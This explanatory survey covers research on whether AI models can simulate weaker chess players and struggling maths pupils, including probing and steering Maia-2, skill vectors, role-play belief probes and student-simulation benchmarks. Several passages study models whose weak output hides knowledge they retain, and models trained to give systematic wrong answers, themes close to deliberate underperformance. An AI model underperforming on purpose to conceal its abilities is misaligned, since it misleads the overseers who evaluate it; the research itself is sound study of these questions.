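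Maia-3, the newest model in the family, takes earlier positions in the game into account. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a version of Maia-3 with 79 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) outperforms Allie, which has 355 million. Badanin's survey of the field mentions Otter, which uses the players' clocks, and Maia4All, which can model an individual player from as few as 20 games.

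The table shows how often each model's top choice was the move the human played. The two columns come from different sets of games, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Model | Tang and colleagues' test | Zhang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (best version) | 40.4% | |
| Leela (best version) | 44.5% | |
| Maia | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 53.3% | |
| GPT-3.5 | | 53.7% |
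| Allie | | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | | 57.1% |

The Maia figure in the first column is for the best single network, and the one in the second is for the network closest to each player's rating. None of these models is likely to match nearly 100% of moves, because people vary too much for even a perfect simulator to do so.

### Does the model win as often as the rating implies?

A model that predicts individual moves well may still play whole games above or below the requested strength. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against Maia and several versions of Allie. Maia used the network closest to the opponent's rating, and the versions of Allie in the table were set to play at the opponent's rating. A perfectly calibrated model would score 50% against opponents of every rating. The researchers estimated each model's rating from its results and measured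 how far it was from its opponents' ratings.

| Model | Estimated rating against 1100-rated players | Estimated rating against 2500-rated players | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie, no search | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie, fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie, search based on predicted thinking time | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

Allie without search played weak opponents at close to the requested strength, but it fell more than 350 points short against the strongest. Zhang and colleagues say that it blundered pieces in ways that strong players don't. Strong players calculate ahead at critical moments, and a network that picks moves without search can't fully replace this. The version in the last row searches further in positions where it predicts that a human would think for longer. This closed the gap against the strongest players, but it also made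 Allie about 60 points stronger against 1100-rated players, for whom it was already slightly too strong.

Adding search raised Allie's rating against the strongest players by almost 400 points but raised its move-matching accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%. A small share of critical moves decides many games, so a study that reports only move-matching accuracy can miss a large error in playing strength.

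How the model picks its move also affects its strength. Suppose that players of some rating find the best move in a position 40% of the time and play each of six worse moves 10% of the time. A model that has learned this distribution perfectly and samples from it will make a mistake 60% of the time, as the players do. If it always plays the most likely move, it will never make a mistake in this position. The effect was smaller for Allie, which performed at 2136 against players rated 2500 when it sampled its moves and at 2260 when it always played its top choice.

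### Prompting general language models with a rating

Maia and Allie learn from millions of games with the players' ratings attached. A general language model has seen chess only in its training text, and much of that chess is in Portable Game Notation, a standard format for recording games. Each record starts with a header, which can give the players' names and ratings, and then lists the moves. The ratings are evidence about how good the next move will be, just as earlier wrong answers on an unsigned answer sheet are evidence about its author.

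Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model that continues text instead of chatting. They gave it the same header for every game, naming the players as Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, with ratings of 2900 and 2800, whoever the real players were. GPT-3.5 matched 53.7% of the human moves, more than Maia did, although it wasn't designed to play chess. Because the header never changed, this result can't show whether the model responds to ratings.

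In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) later gave the same model headers with the players' real ratings and the time limit. On a benchmark based on Zhang and colleagues' data, it matched 55.0% of the moves, a gain of 1.3 points. Much of this gain could come from differences between the two set-ups rather than from the real ratings, because Allie also scored 0.7 points higher in this test than in its own paper, and Maia scored about a point lower.

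In the winter of 2023–24, researchers tested the effect of skill more directly on the chat version, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave it unfinished games and asked for the best next move. It did markedly better when the players were rated 1800 or more than when they were rated below 1400. A model that predicts the players' moves would behave this way, because it could infer their strength from the earlier moves. But games between weak players also lead to stranger positions, in which any model may play worse or make more illegal moves, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 Turbo was imitating weak players.

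One prompt in the same experiments asked the model to play at a rating of 2000, and removing this request made very little difference. Changes unrelated to chess skill, such as adding examples of correctly written moves, affected the results much more. The researchers didn't report asking for a low rating such as 1100, so they tested only whether a request could make the model play better.

An earlier paper, *ChessGPT* (2023), presents a language model trained on chess games and writing about chess. Here too, changing the rating in the prompt changed the quality of the model's moves only slightly. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned one average way of playing for all ratings.

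UniMaia shows that developers can train a model to respond to a written rating. Siu and Istead used ChessGPT's base model to read a written prompt and connected it to a strong version of Leela, which they left unchanged. They then trained the connecting parts, and slightly adjusted the text model, on human games with prompts that described the players. As they raised the rating in the prompt, the probabilities of the most likely moves shifted gradually in example positions from the opening, middlegame and endgame. Small changes in the wording of a prompt could still noticeably change the model's play.

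However, UniMaia is a specialised chess system. A search of recent papers found no 2025 or 2026 test that measured how strongly current general models play when told to play at each of several ratings. The closest available results are for GPT-3.5 models, which are several generations old.

### Training data without weak players

A model can't learn how weak players move if it never sees their games. OpenAI researchers reported in 2023 that the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data came only from players rated 1800 or higher, which is above the average Lichess player's rating.

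Badanin describes a similar filter for CHSM8. He kept only games in which both players were rated at least 1800, and removed very fast games, games involving bots, and games that ended because a player ran out of time or left. These filters reduced the archive from 7.95 billion games to 1.07 billion. He also cut each game at the point where the player to move had less than 15 seconds left, which removes many of the errors people make in a hurry. These choices are sensible for a model meant as a base for others to build on, but they make the data much less useful for portraying a typical player.

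To play at 1100, such a model would have to extrapolate from the differences between, say, 1800-rated and 2400-rated players. UniMaia's behaviour suggests that this may not work. Its training data included no players rated below 600, because Lichess didn't allow lower ratings. When Siu and Istead asked it to play at ratings far below that, its play partly reverted towards stronger moves. They think this was probably due to the strong Leela network inside it and the shortage of games by very weak players.

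A filter like this is another reason a pure predictor might leave out mistakes, so GPT-4 could play too well as a beginner without pursuing correct answers. GPT-4 may still know something about how beginners play, since books and forum posts describe their mistakes, and players rated above 1800 blunder too. To isolate the filter's effect, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in the rating cut-off.

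### Unable to play that well, or unwilling to play that badly

A general model can miss a requested rating by playing too weakly or too well. Until recently, general models played so weakly that it was hard to test for the second problem. In *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), 44 models each played 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Models without special training in reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average. They lost 72% of games because they failed to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly proposing invalid moves.

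A model that loses through illegal moves, or can't beat an opponent that moves at random, isn't simulating a weak human. A beginner who tries an illegal move can take it back and choose another, and most beginners would beat a random opponent. The best model that Kolasani and colleagues tested against a real chess engine, OpenAI's o3 on its low reasoning setting, reached an estimated rating of 758 on a scale based on chess.com's. A model at this level could not have simulated a player rated 1500.

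Current models are much stronger. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had three models, all on high reasoning settings, play 32 games each against engines of different strengths. They estimated Lichess ratings of 1822 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster. These figures can't be compared directly with o3's 758, because the scales differ and Kolasani and colleagues made models fetch the board through a series of requests, without showing them the earlier moves.

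The estimates are also rough. Kolasani and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of a rating based on N games, where E is the expected score:

95% interval = ± 1.96 × 400 / (ln 10 × √(N × E(1 − E)))

With 32 games against evenly matched opponents, this comes to about 120 points either way, and it grows when the opponents are much stronger or weaker. The 130-point difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be chance. Even so, both models play well above the level of the average Lichess player, so a lack of skill would no longer stop them from simulating one.

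It would now be easy to tell if a model played too well for the rating it was asked to simulate. If GPT-5.6 Sol were asked to play at 1100 but played its best, its expected score against 1100-rated players would be above 0.99, while a faithful simulation would score 0.5. A player who wins half of all games has about a 0.1% chance of winning ten in a row, so ten straight wins would be strong evidence that the model was not playing at 1100. If the same model tried to play at 2700, it would score about 0.03 against players of that rating.

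A fuller test would ask one model for a range of ratings, say from 800 to 2600, and plot its actual strength against the requested one. Allie without search followed the request at the bottom of the range and fell short at the top, as a good imitator with limited skill should. A model that always played at full strength would produce a flat line. A model trained on games by players above 1800 might match the requested rating down to about 1800 and then level off. Badanin's figures suggest that about 100 games at each requested rating would measure strength to within 70 points, enough to distinguish ratings several hundred points apart.

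The plot alone could not rule out a model that reaches 1100 by giving away its queen every few games. Maia-2, one of the specialised predictors, could help to catch this because it assigns a probability to each move for a player of a given rating. Researchers could check whether the model's bad moves are likely for players rated 1100. If Maia-2 gives them a low probability at every rating, the model is not making the mistakes that a weak human would.

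## When a model plays a weaker player, is the knowledge missing or unused?

Suppose Maia-2, set to play at a low rating, leaves a knight where the opponent can take it for free. The knowledge that the knight is under attack may be missing because the low rating removed it from the network's internal state, or it may be present but unused because the rating changed how it affects the choice of move. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these happens.

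Yudkowsky and his commenter also disagreed about this. The actress who performs an error she foresaw still knows the right answer, but a model that copies a faulty method may never compute it.

Maia-2 takes the rating as an input, so the researchers could change only the rating and keep the board and the network's weights fixed. The model sorts ratings into 11 levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The first part of the network encodes the board without using the rating. Two attention blocks, which combine parts of the encoded board, then use the rating to adjust what they combine. An output layer turns the resulting 1,024 numbers into a score for each move.

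Jiao and colleagues ran Maia-2 at all 11 rating levels on positions from Lichess. They kept 2.28 million positions in which it chose a worse move at low ratings and the engine's best move from some rating upwards. Of these, they kept the roughly 1.15 million where the move at the lowest level was a blunder, meaning it lowered the win probability by more than 10 percentage points.

### Reading chess concepts with linear probes

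A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as its input. For a state z, it computes:

P(concept is present) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on positions where they already know the answer. A probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it can't work out much chess by itself. If the probe is accurate, the network's state must already contain the concept in a form that is easy to read.

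The experiment used 172 concepts that a program can check on the current board. Of these, 128 concern threats on particular squares, such as whether a player has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins, danger to the king and control of open files. In 93.6% of the selected positions, the high-rated move dealt with at least one concept that the low-rated move did not.

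Jiao and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept, rating level and attention block. Half the positions contained the concept, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probes averaged 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy for a given concept varied little across the 11 rating levels, with an average standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points.

Probes could be equally accurate at every level even if the network stored the concepts differently at each one. To check this, the researchers applied the probes from each level to the states from every other level, and accuracy averaged about 95.5%. Probes from the highest level scored about 93% on states from the lowest. The rating changes the internal state slightly, but information about these concepts can be read in almost the same way at every level.

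### Recovering the stronger moves

If the information is still there, a limited change to the network might recover the better move. The researchers first retrained only the output layer, which contains 8.2% of the network's parameters, to choose the best move at every rating. They froze the rest of the network, so the states that the probes had read could not change. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions.

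Their other method used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites an internal state as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then rebuilds the state from them. Training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here x is the original state, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and λ sets how strongly training favours having few features active. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something recognisable, such as a threat to the queen. *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* notes that games make this easier to check because the true board is known at every move.

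Steering means changing a model's internal numbers while it runs. Jiao and colleagues found the features that best separated positions with a concept from positions without it, multiplied them by between 2 and 20, and passed the rebuilt numbers to the rest of the network. As a control, they did the same with random features. The table shows how often Maia-2 then chose the best move in positions held back from training.

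| Rating | Unchanged | Steering random features | Steering relevant features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Steering multiplied the features, so it could not switch on one that was at zero, and its gains came from strengthening signals that were already there. The probes' average accuracy rose by only 0.86 points after steering, so the better moves did not come from a large increase in the information the probes could read.

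The retrained output layer might have succeeded only because it was trained on low-rated states. To check this, the researchers trained new output layers using only states from the highest level. These layers still chose the best move 80.0% of the time on states from below 1200, so an output layer that works for strong play also works on the states behind weak play.

An output layer trained on one concept did worse than unchanged Maia-2 on positions involving other concepts, except in the lowest band. The researchers take this as evidence that retraining did not simply produce a stronger player. The result also points to a weakness in the test. Every position used to train and test a layer contained its concept, and the best move always dealt with that concept. A layer trained on threats to e4 could therefore do well by always saving the piece on e4. A real player first has to notice which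 of many features matters, but the layer did not, because the positions had been chosen for that feature. The 82.8% is best read as a measure of how well Maia-2 can play from its low-rated states when given a strong hint.

Even with that reservation, a model's weak behaviour can understate what it knows.

### Why the retraining doesn't locate the change

A successful repair to the output layer does not show that Maia-2 normally adjusts its skill there. For example, a simplified model's state could contain only two numbers. The first measures the threat to a knight, with 0 meaning no threat, and the second measures how tempting it is to take a pawn. The output layer scores saving the knight as the first number and taking the pawn as three times the second.

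| | State | Score for saving the knight | Score for taking the pawn | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rating | (4, 1) | 4 | 3 | Saves the knight |
| Low rating | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 | Takes the pawn |
| Low rating, retrained output layer | (2, 1) | 4 | 3 | Saves the knight |

The retrained layer in the last row fixes the move by counting the first number twice, but the rating had its effect earlier, when it halved the threat signal. In Maia-2, too, the rating enters only through the attention blocks, and the output layer is the same for every rating, so the difference between weak and strong play must arise before that layer. Jiao and colleagues say that their interventions show which decisions can be recovered, not where the original adjustment happens.

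The example also shows that knowledge can be partly missing and partly unused. A probe that checks whether the first number is above 1 will detect the threat at both ratings, even though the signal is half as strong at the low rating. So low ratings may weaken the signal even if probe accuracy barely changes.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines how the newer Maia-3 adjusts to skill level, and reports that the model uses its deeper attention layers more at higher skill settings. In Maia-2, simple facts about the board reach the attention blocks intact at every rating, so a low rating could remove them only if the blocks erased them. Maia-3 combines the rating with the board from the start, so repeating the probe experiment on it would be a harder test of whether knowledge goes missing.

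### Selected positions and simple concepts

The researchers chose positions in which Maia-2 always blunders at the lowest rating level and always finds the best move at the highest, so the steep rise in the unchanged column partly reflects the selection. Tang and colleagues found that about 22% of positions showed a switch from a worse move to the best one. In the newer study, only half of the candidate positions also met the blunder condition. If those rates carry over, the result covers roughly one position in nine, and Maia-2's weak play in other positions could have a different cause.

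The concepts also leave out much of what separates strong players from weak ones, because all 172 can be checked on the current board and so don't measure planning several moves ahead. Tang and colleagues had already probed Maia-2 for a few concepts. Their probes could tell whether a player had two bishops or could capture the queen, and did so equally well at all ratings, but they recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position better at higher ratings. This suggests that low ratings may remove some of the network's judgement about who is winning while leaving simpler facts in place.

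Probes also can't show that a network uses the information they find. A novice who leaves a knight undefended sees the same board as an expert, so in that sense the novice also has the information that the knight can be attacked. Steering gives better evidence of use, because strengthening the relevant features changed the moves. But it recovered much less than retraining did, and the researchers don't claim that unused knowledge is the only reason Maia-2 plays worse at low ratings.

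### Estimating skill from the moves alone

Maia-2 receives the rating directly, but a language model usually has to infer a writer's skill from the text. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, showed that small models do this for chess. He trained two of them, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million Lichess games, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board.

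Karvonen then trained a probe to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 69.3% of the time on a copy with random weights. A probe can pick up some clues to skill from any network that processes the moves, so training accounts for the 21-point difference.

To test whether the models used this estimate, Karvonen averaged their internal states over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players to get a "skill vector". He added this vector to the models' states to raise their skill and subtracted it to lower their skill. The table shows the share of points that the models won against Stockfish's lowest level, whose rating he put at about 1300.

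| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The results from games that began with 20 random moves fit the idea that a model infers a weak player from bad play. Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill, and adding the skill vector raised the larger model's score by a factor of 2.6. The model could evidently play better than it did. But even with the vector, it scored well below its level from a normal start, so the strange positions probably hurt it in other ways too.

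Subtracting the vector made the models much weaker, but more than 98% of their moves were still legal, which rules out severe damage to the models. Karvonen measured their results against Stockfish, not whether their moves resembled those of weak human players.

### Language models in character

Neither Maia-2 nor Karvonen's models are general language models, and Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way. Some earlier evidence suggests that they might. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could usually still read the correct answer from the middle layers. Information can also go unused when a model isn't playing a role. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one test,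 a probe identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had answered incorrectly.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied characters with outdated beliefs by prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. They used probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. Prompting changed the model's answers but had little effect on the probes' output. Even after further training on 300 in-character answers, false statements that the character would have believed moved only 0.05 of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. A more intensive form of character training moved them by 0.124. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probes might track something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

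Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes. They replayed a conversation in which a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Afterwards, their probe for factual answers gave reversed readings on questions about chakras but still worked on general science questions. The reversal was much weaker after a story that was plainly fiction. Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

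Because of these reversals, a probe trained outside a role can misread the model once it is in one. In chess, the researchers could check for this by testing probes trained at one rating on another, because a program can determine from the board whether a knight is under attack, whatever rating Maia-2 is playing at. Repeating the experiment with a language model playing a weak pupil would require the same check, and independent evidence that the prompt produces a pupil of the intended level.

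## Can models make the mistakes that students make?

Researchers can often write down the rule behind a wrong answer in school arithmetic, which is hard to do for a weak chess player's blunder. This is because many arithmetic misconceptions work like a procedure, in which the pupil follows the same steps every time and one of the steps is wrong.

*MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) describes pupils who borrow in subtraction but forget to take one away from the next column. In 408 − 384, such a pupil gets 8 − 4 = 4 in the ones column. In the tens column, they can't take 8 from 0, so they borrow and get 10 − 8 = 2. They should then reduce the 4 in the hundreds column to 3, but they leave it and get 4 − 3 = 1. Their answer is 124 instead of 24. The table applies this method to two more problems and compares it with another mistake, subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each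 column.

| Problem | Correct answer | Borrows without reducing the next column | Subtracts the smaller digit from the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 − 125 | 57 | 67 | 63 |
| 408 − 384 | 24 | 124 | 184 |
| 561 − 526 | 35 | 45 | 45 |

On 561 − 526, the two faulty methods happen to give the same answer.

The idea that pupils' errors come from bugs, small changes to a correct procedure like one faulty line in a computer program, dates from the 1970s. *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) presented a system that detects a pupil's mistakes and explains them. Once a program has found the bug, it can run the altered procedure on a new problem to predict the pupil's answer. Brown and Van Lehn (1980) report that their group used two such programs, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, to analyse thousands of pupils' work and build a large catalogue of subtraction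 bugs. They also proposed that bugs arise when a pupil gets stuck partway through a procedure and improvises a repair.

*The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992; a different Burton) reports that programs of this kind failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Some of those children may have made slips, switched methods partway through or followed a rule that wasn't in the catalogue. A simulator built only from known bugs would leave these children out.

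### The competence paradox

A language model that plays a pupil has usually learned both the faulty procedure and the correct one, so it can slip back into the correct one, which a program that runs only the faulty procedure can't do. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* uses the term "competence paradox" for the problem of asking a broadly capable model to behave like someone who knows only part of the subject. The paper argues that a model can't unlearn an expert's methods on request, so those methods still influence what it writes as a novice.

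The results for Maia-2 suggest that a network can retain knowledge and still play weakly. Retained knowledge therefore need not prevent a model from simulating a pupil, as long as the simulated pupil's answers and explanations don't reveal it.

The paper therefore defines student simulation as generating text within an epistemic boundary, a statement of what the pupil can draw on at a given moment. The boundary covers concepts, strategies, ways of representing a problem and resources such as worked examples, as well as the gaps and misconceptions that cause the pupil's errors. For the pupil who got 124, it might include single-digit subtraction and the idea of borrowing, but leave out reducing the next column and checking an answer by adding.

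To stay within this boundary, the simulated pupil has to make the error whenever a problem requires borrowing, and only then. Its explanations should follow from the same faulty method and stay consistent across similar problems and over a long conversation. Using an expert's shortcut or making a random mistake would break the boundary.

The boundary must also specify how teaching changes the pupil's state. Once a teacher has explained why the next column loses one, the pupil might begin to reduce it. The paper adds that a realistic pupil may rely on a teacher's prompts and get worse when the prompts stop, whereas a model might apply the lesson everywhere at once. It proposes that anyone who builds a simulated pupil declare one of five levels, which the table illustrates with examples from subtraction.

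| Level | What determines the pupil's answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing is specified | "Act like a weak pupil" |
| E1 | A fixed set of skills or errors | The pupil can't borrow, whatever the teacher does |
| E2 | Progress through a course | The pupil starts borrowing correctly in the sixth lesson |
| E3 | An explicit, stable misconception | The pupil never reduces the next column after borrowing |
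| E4 | Knowledge and learning fitted to records of real pupils | After a hint, the pupil gives up the faulty method as often as real pupils do |

Some uses don't require the highest level. Someone who wants to know how hard an exam question is needs simulated pupils who get it right as often as real ones do, while a trainee teacher needs a simulated pupil whose thinking changes during the lesson. The level describes only what the builder intended, so researchers still have to test whether the model stays within the boundary.

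### Playing an average pupil

The simplest boundary is a school grade. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested 11 models on 489 multiple-choice maths and reading questions for grades 4, 8 and 12. The questions came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US test that Acquaye and colleagues also used. The models answered first without a persona and then as an average pupil in the grade.

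To compare models with pupils, the researchers used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

If a share p of real pupils get a question right, its difficulty is about ln[(1 − p) / p]. For a question that 80% of pupils get right, the difficulty is −1.39. The average pupil, whose ability is 0, therefore has an 80% chance of answering it correctly. A pupil with an ability of 1 has a 92% chance and ranks at the 84th percentile. A model that plays an average pupil faithfully should rank at the 50th percentile. The table shows where five of the models ranked on the grade 8 questions.

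| Model | Maths, as itself | Maths, as an average pupil | Reading, as itself | Reading, as an average pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.5 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 98.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.9 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 92.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.8 | 11.7 | 98.2 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 22.5 | 98.2 | 7.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 49.0 | 84.8 | 69.1 |

The two strongest models in the table barely changed. Qwen2.5-7B overcorrected, falling on grade 4 reading from the 98th percentile to the 5th, about the level of random guessing. Averaged over the models, the instruction moved scores closer to the 50th percentile in both subjects and all three grades, but they remained 15 to 31 points away. No combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil in every subject and grade.

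One of the three prompts would have caused a mismatch between models and pupils even if a model had followed it perfectly. Under that prompt, the model had to decide whether an average pupil would probably get the question right, and give the correct answer if so. If 70% of pupils get each question right, a model that follows this instruction will answer every question correctly, while the average pupil gets 30% wrong. The models are from early 2025 or before, so the percentiles don't describe current ones.

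Some models came close to the average pupil because they were weak at the subject. Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised for maths, ranked at the 36th percentile on grade 8 reading without being told to act as a pupil. Researchers have tried to use such weaknesses by having weaker models stand in for weaker pupils. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that one attempt, on questions from a database course, produced difficulty estimates that correlated with the real ones at only 0.348. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) notes that the researchers behind this method also needed real pupils' answers to choose the models.

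The simulated classes in Acquaye and colleagues' study did better at judging question difficulty. If one question is hard for real pupils and another is easy, their estimates rank the two correctly 77–90% of the time. This is consistent with Srivatsa and colleagues' results, because a ranking of questions, like a correlation, doesn't measure how able the simulated pupils are overall.

### Applying a known misconception

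A prompt can also describe a misconception instead of naming a grade. To test this on a large scale, Chen and colleagues turned 101 misconceptions from research on learning into small programs. Each program can solve several types of problem (498 in all) both correctly and with the misconception. One misconception treats √(a² + b²) as a + b. A program applying it gives 13 for √(x² + 25) when x is 8, and gives 11 instead of about 8.5 for the straight-line distance to a point 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north.

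Nine open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, then had to reproduce the programs' answers. In one task, the model received a description of the misconception and had to answer as a student who holds it. In the other, it received one wrong answer from a student and had to predict that student's answer to another problem.

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem correctly | 65.7% |
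| Answer as a student with a described misconception | 32.3% |
| Predict the student's answer to the same type of problem | 56.1% |
| Predict the student's answer to a different type of problem | 40.5% |
| The same, after seeing the student's working | 46.5% |

The models applied a described misconception about half as well as they solved the problem correctly. Llama-3.1-8B solved 63.8% of the problems but applied the misconception to 6.7%. The researchers suggest that a description such as "students distribute square roots over addition" leaves the model to work out which steps to change, while a worked example shows those steps. They also think training teaches models to correct misconceptions instead of acting them out.

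The comparison between descriptions and examples doesn't isolate their effects, because the prompts also gave the model different roles. The model had to play the student when given a description, but predict the student's answer as an expert when given an example. The expert role may have improved the match, since Hu and colleagues similarly found that assistants matched people better when they stated percentages than when they answered directly.

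The answers scored as right in this test also come from programs. A program applies its faulty rule to every suitable problem, while a real pupil may apply it to bare fractions and then add slices of pizza correctly, or the reverse. So when a model fails to carry the misconception over to a word problem, a real pupil might not have carried it over either.

### Predicting a pupil's next message

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* compares models with real pupils, using online chats between middle-school pupils and human tutors on the learning platform Eedi. Each chat was about one multiple-choice maths question. For every message a pupil sent, a model saw the conversation up to that point and wrote its own version. The researchers checked whether the two messages did the same kind of thing, such as answering a question or asking for information. If the tutor had asked something, they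 also checked whether the two replies were both right or both wrong. Where the pupil had made an error, they checked whether the model made the same one.

Some simulators were large models given only a prompt. Others were small models that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on 1,147 of the conversations. They then gave one version preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two candidate replies. They tested the simulators on 382 other conversations.

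| Simulator | Same kind of message | Both right or both wrong | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1, with a summary of the pupil's behaviour | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, with preference training | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% |

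The prompted models did slightly better than the fine-tuned ones in the third column only because they usually gave the right answer, as the pupils did. When the pupils made errors, the prompted models almost never made the same ones. Fine-tuning roughly tripled the rate of matching errors compared with the simple prompt, but only to 6.6%. Preference training lowered the rate slightly, probably because few of the candidate replies contained the pupil's error, so the training could rarely reward it.

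Nobody knows how high a perfect simulator would score, because many errors are slips that no simulator can predict. But unpredictability doesn't fully explain the low scores. The prompt in the third row included a summary of the real pupil's behavior in the same conversation, including their errors, and GPT-4.1 still reproduced fewer than one error in five.

Three people who had taught or tutored maths repeated the comparison on a smaller set of messages. They judged that the model with preference training made the same error as the pupil 6.1% of the time, compared with 4.1% for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt and 24.5% for GPT-4.1 with the summary. The order was the same as in the automatic scores.

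Fine-tuning helped more with style. Real pupils wrote about 4 words per message, the fine-tuned model with preference training wrote about 2, and GPT-4.1 wrote about 11 when given an example conversation to copy. Where a real pupil wrote "yes", one prompted model replied with a punctuated sentence. But the fine-tuned models wrote in much the same way for every pupil, whereas some real pupils were talkative and others sounded helpless throughout.

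### Giving up a mistake too easily

A model that simulates a student's misconception correctly at first may still drop it at the wrong time. Do and colleagues tested this by telling models that they were a student who had given a certain wrong answer, then sending one of three kinds of feedback. For example, if the student worked out 1/2 + 1/4 by adding the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately, targeted feedback explains that the fractions need a common denominator. Misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception, such as one about multiplication. Generic feedback says only that the answer is wrong.

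The researchers call a move to the correct answer a flip. A faithful student should flip mainly after targeted feedback, so they score each model by comparing its flip rates:

selective flip score = F(targeted) − ½ [F(misaligned) + F(generic)]

A score of 1 means the model flips only after targeted feedback, and a score near 0 means the content of the feedback makes no difference. The researchers tested seven models on two sets of problems. The table shows results for five of the models on problems from MalruleLib.

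| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Selective flip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

Most of the models gave the correct answer after nearly any feedback. Models that were better at solving the problems had lower scores, and asking a model to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference. The models usually engaged with the feedback and gave a plausible explanation for the correct answer, which suggests that they had solved the problem again. They rarely just agreed with the teacher and changed the number. In one example, a thinking model received misaligned feedback and corrected itself by reasoning that an absolute value can't be negative, a point found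 only in the targeted feedback.

The prompts gave the student's wrong answer but didn't state the misconception behind it, so a model might have had no particular false belief to hold on to. Do and colleagues partly addressed this by asking models to explain their wrong answer before they received feedback. Several of the stronger models gave a coherent explanation that matched the intended misconception, but still corrected themselves after any feedback.

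The experiment didn't include real pupils, and it isn't clear how selective they would be. Some pupils who hear "that's not correct, try again" will find their own mistake. A faithful simulation of a class might therefore score well below 1, though probably not as low as 0.01.

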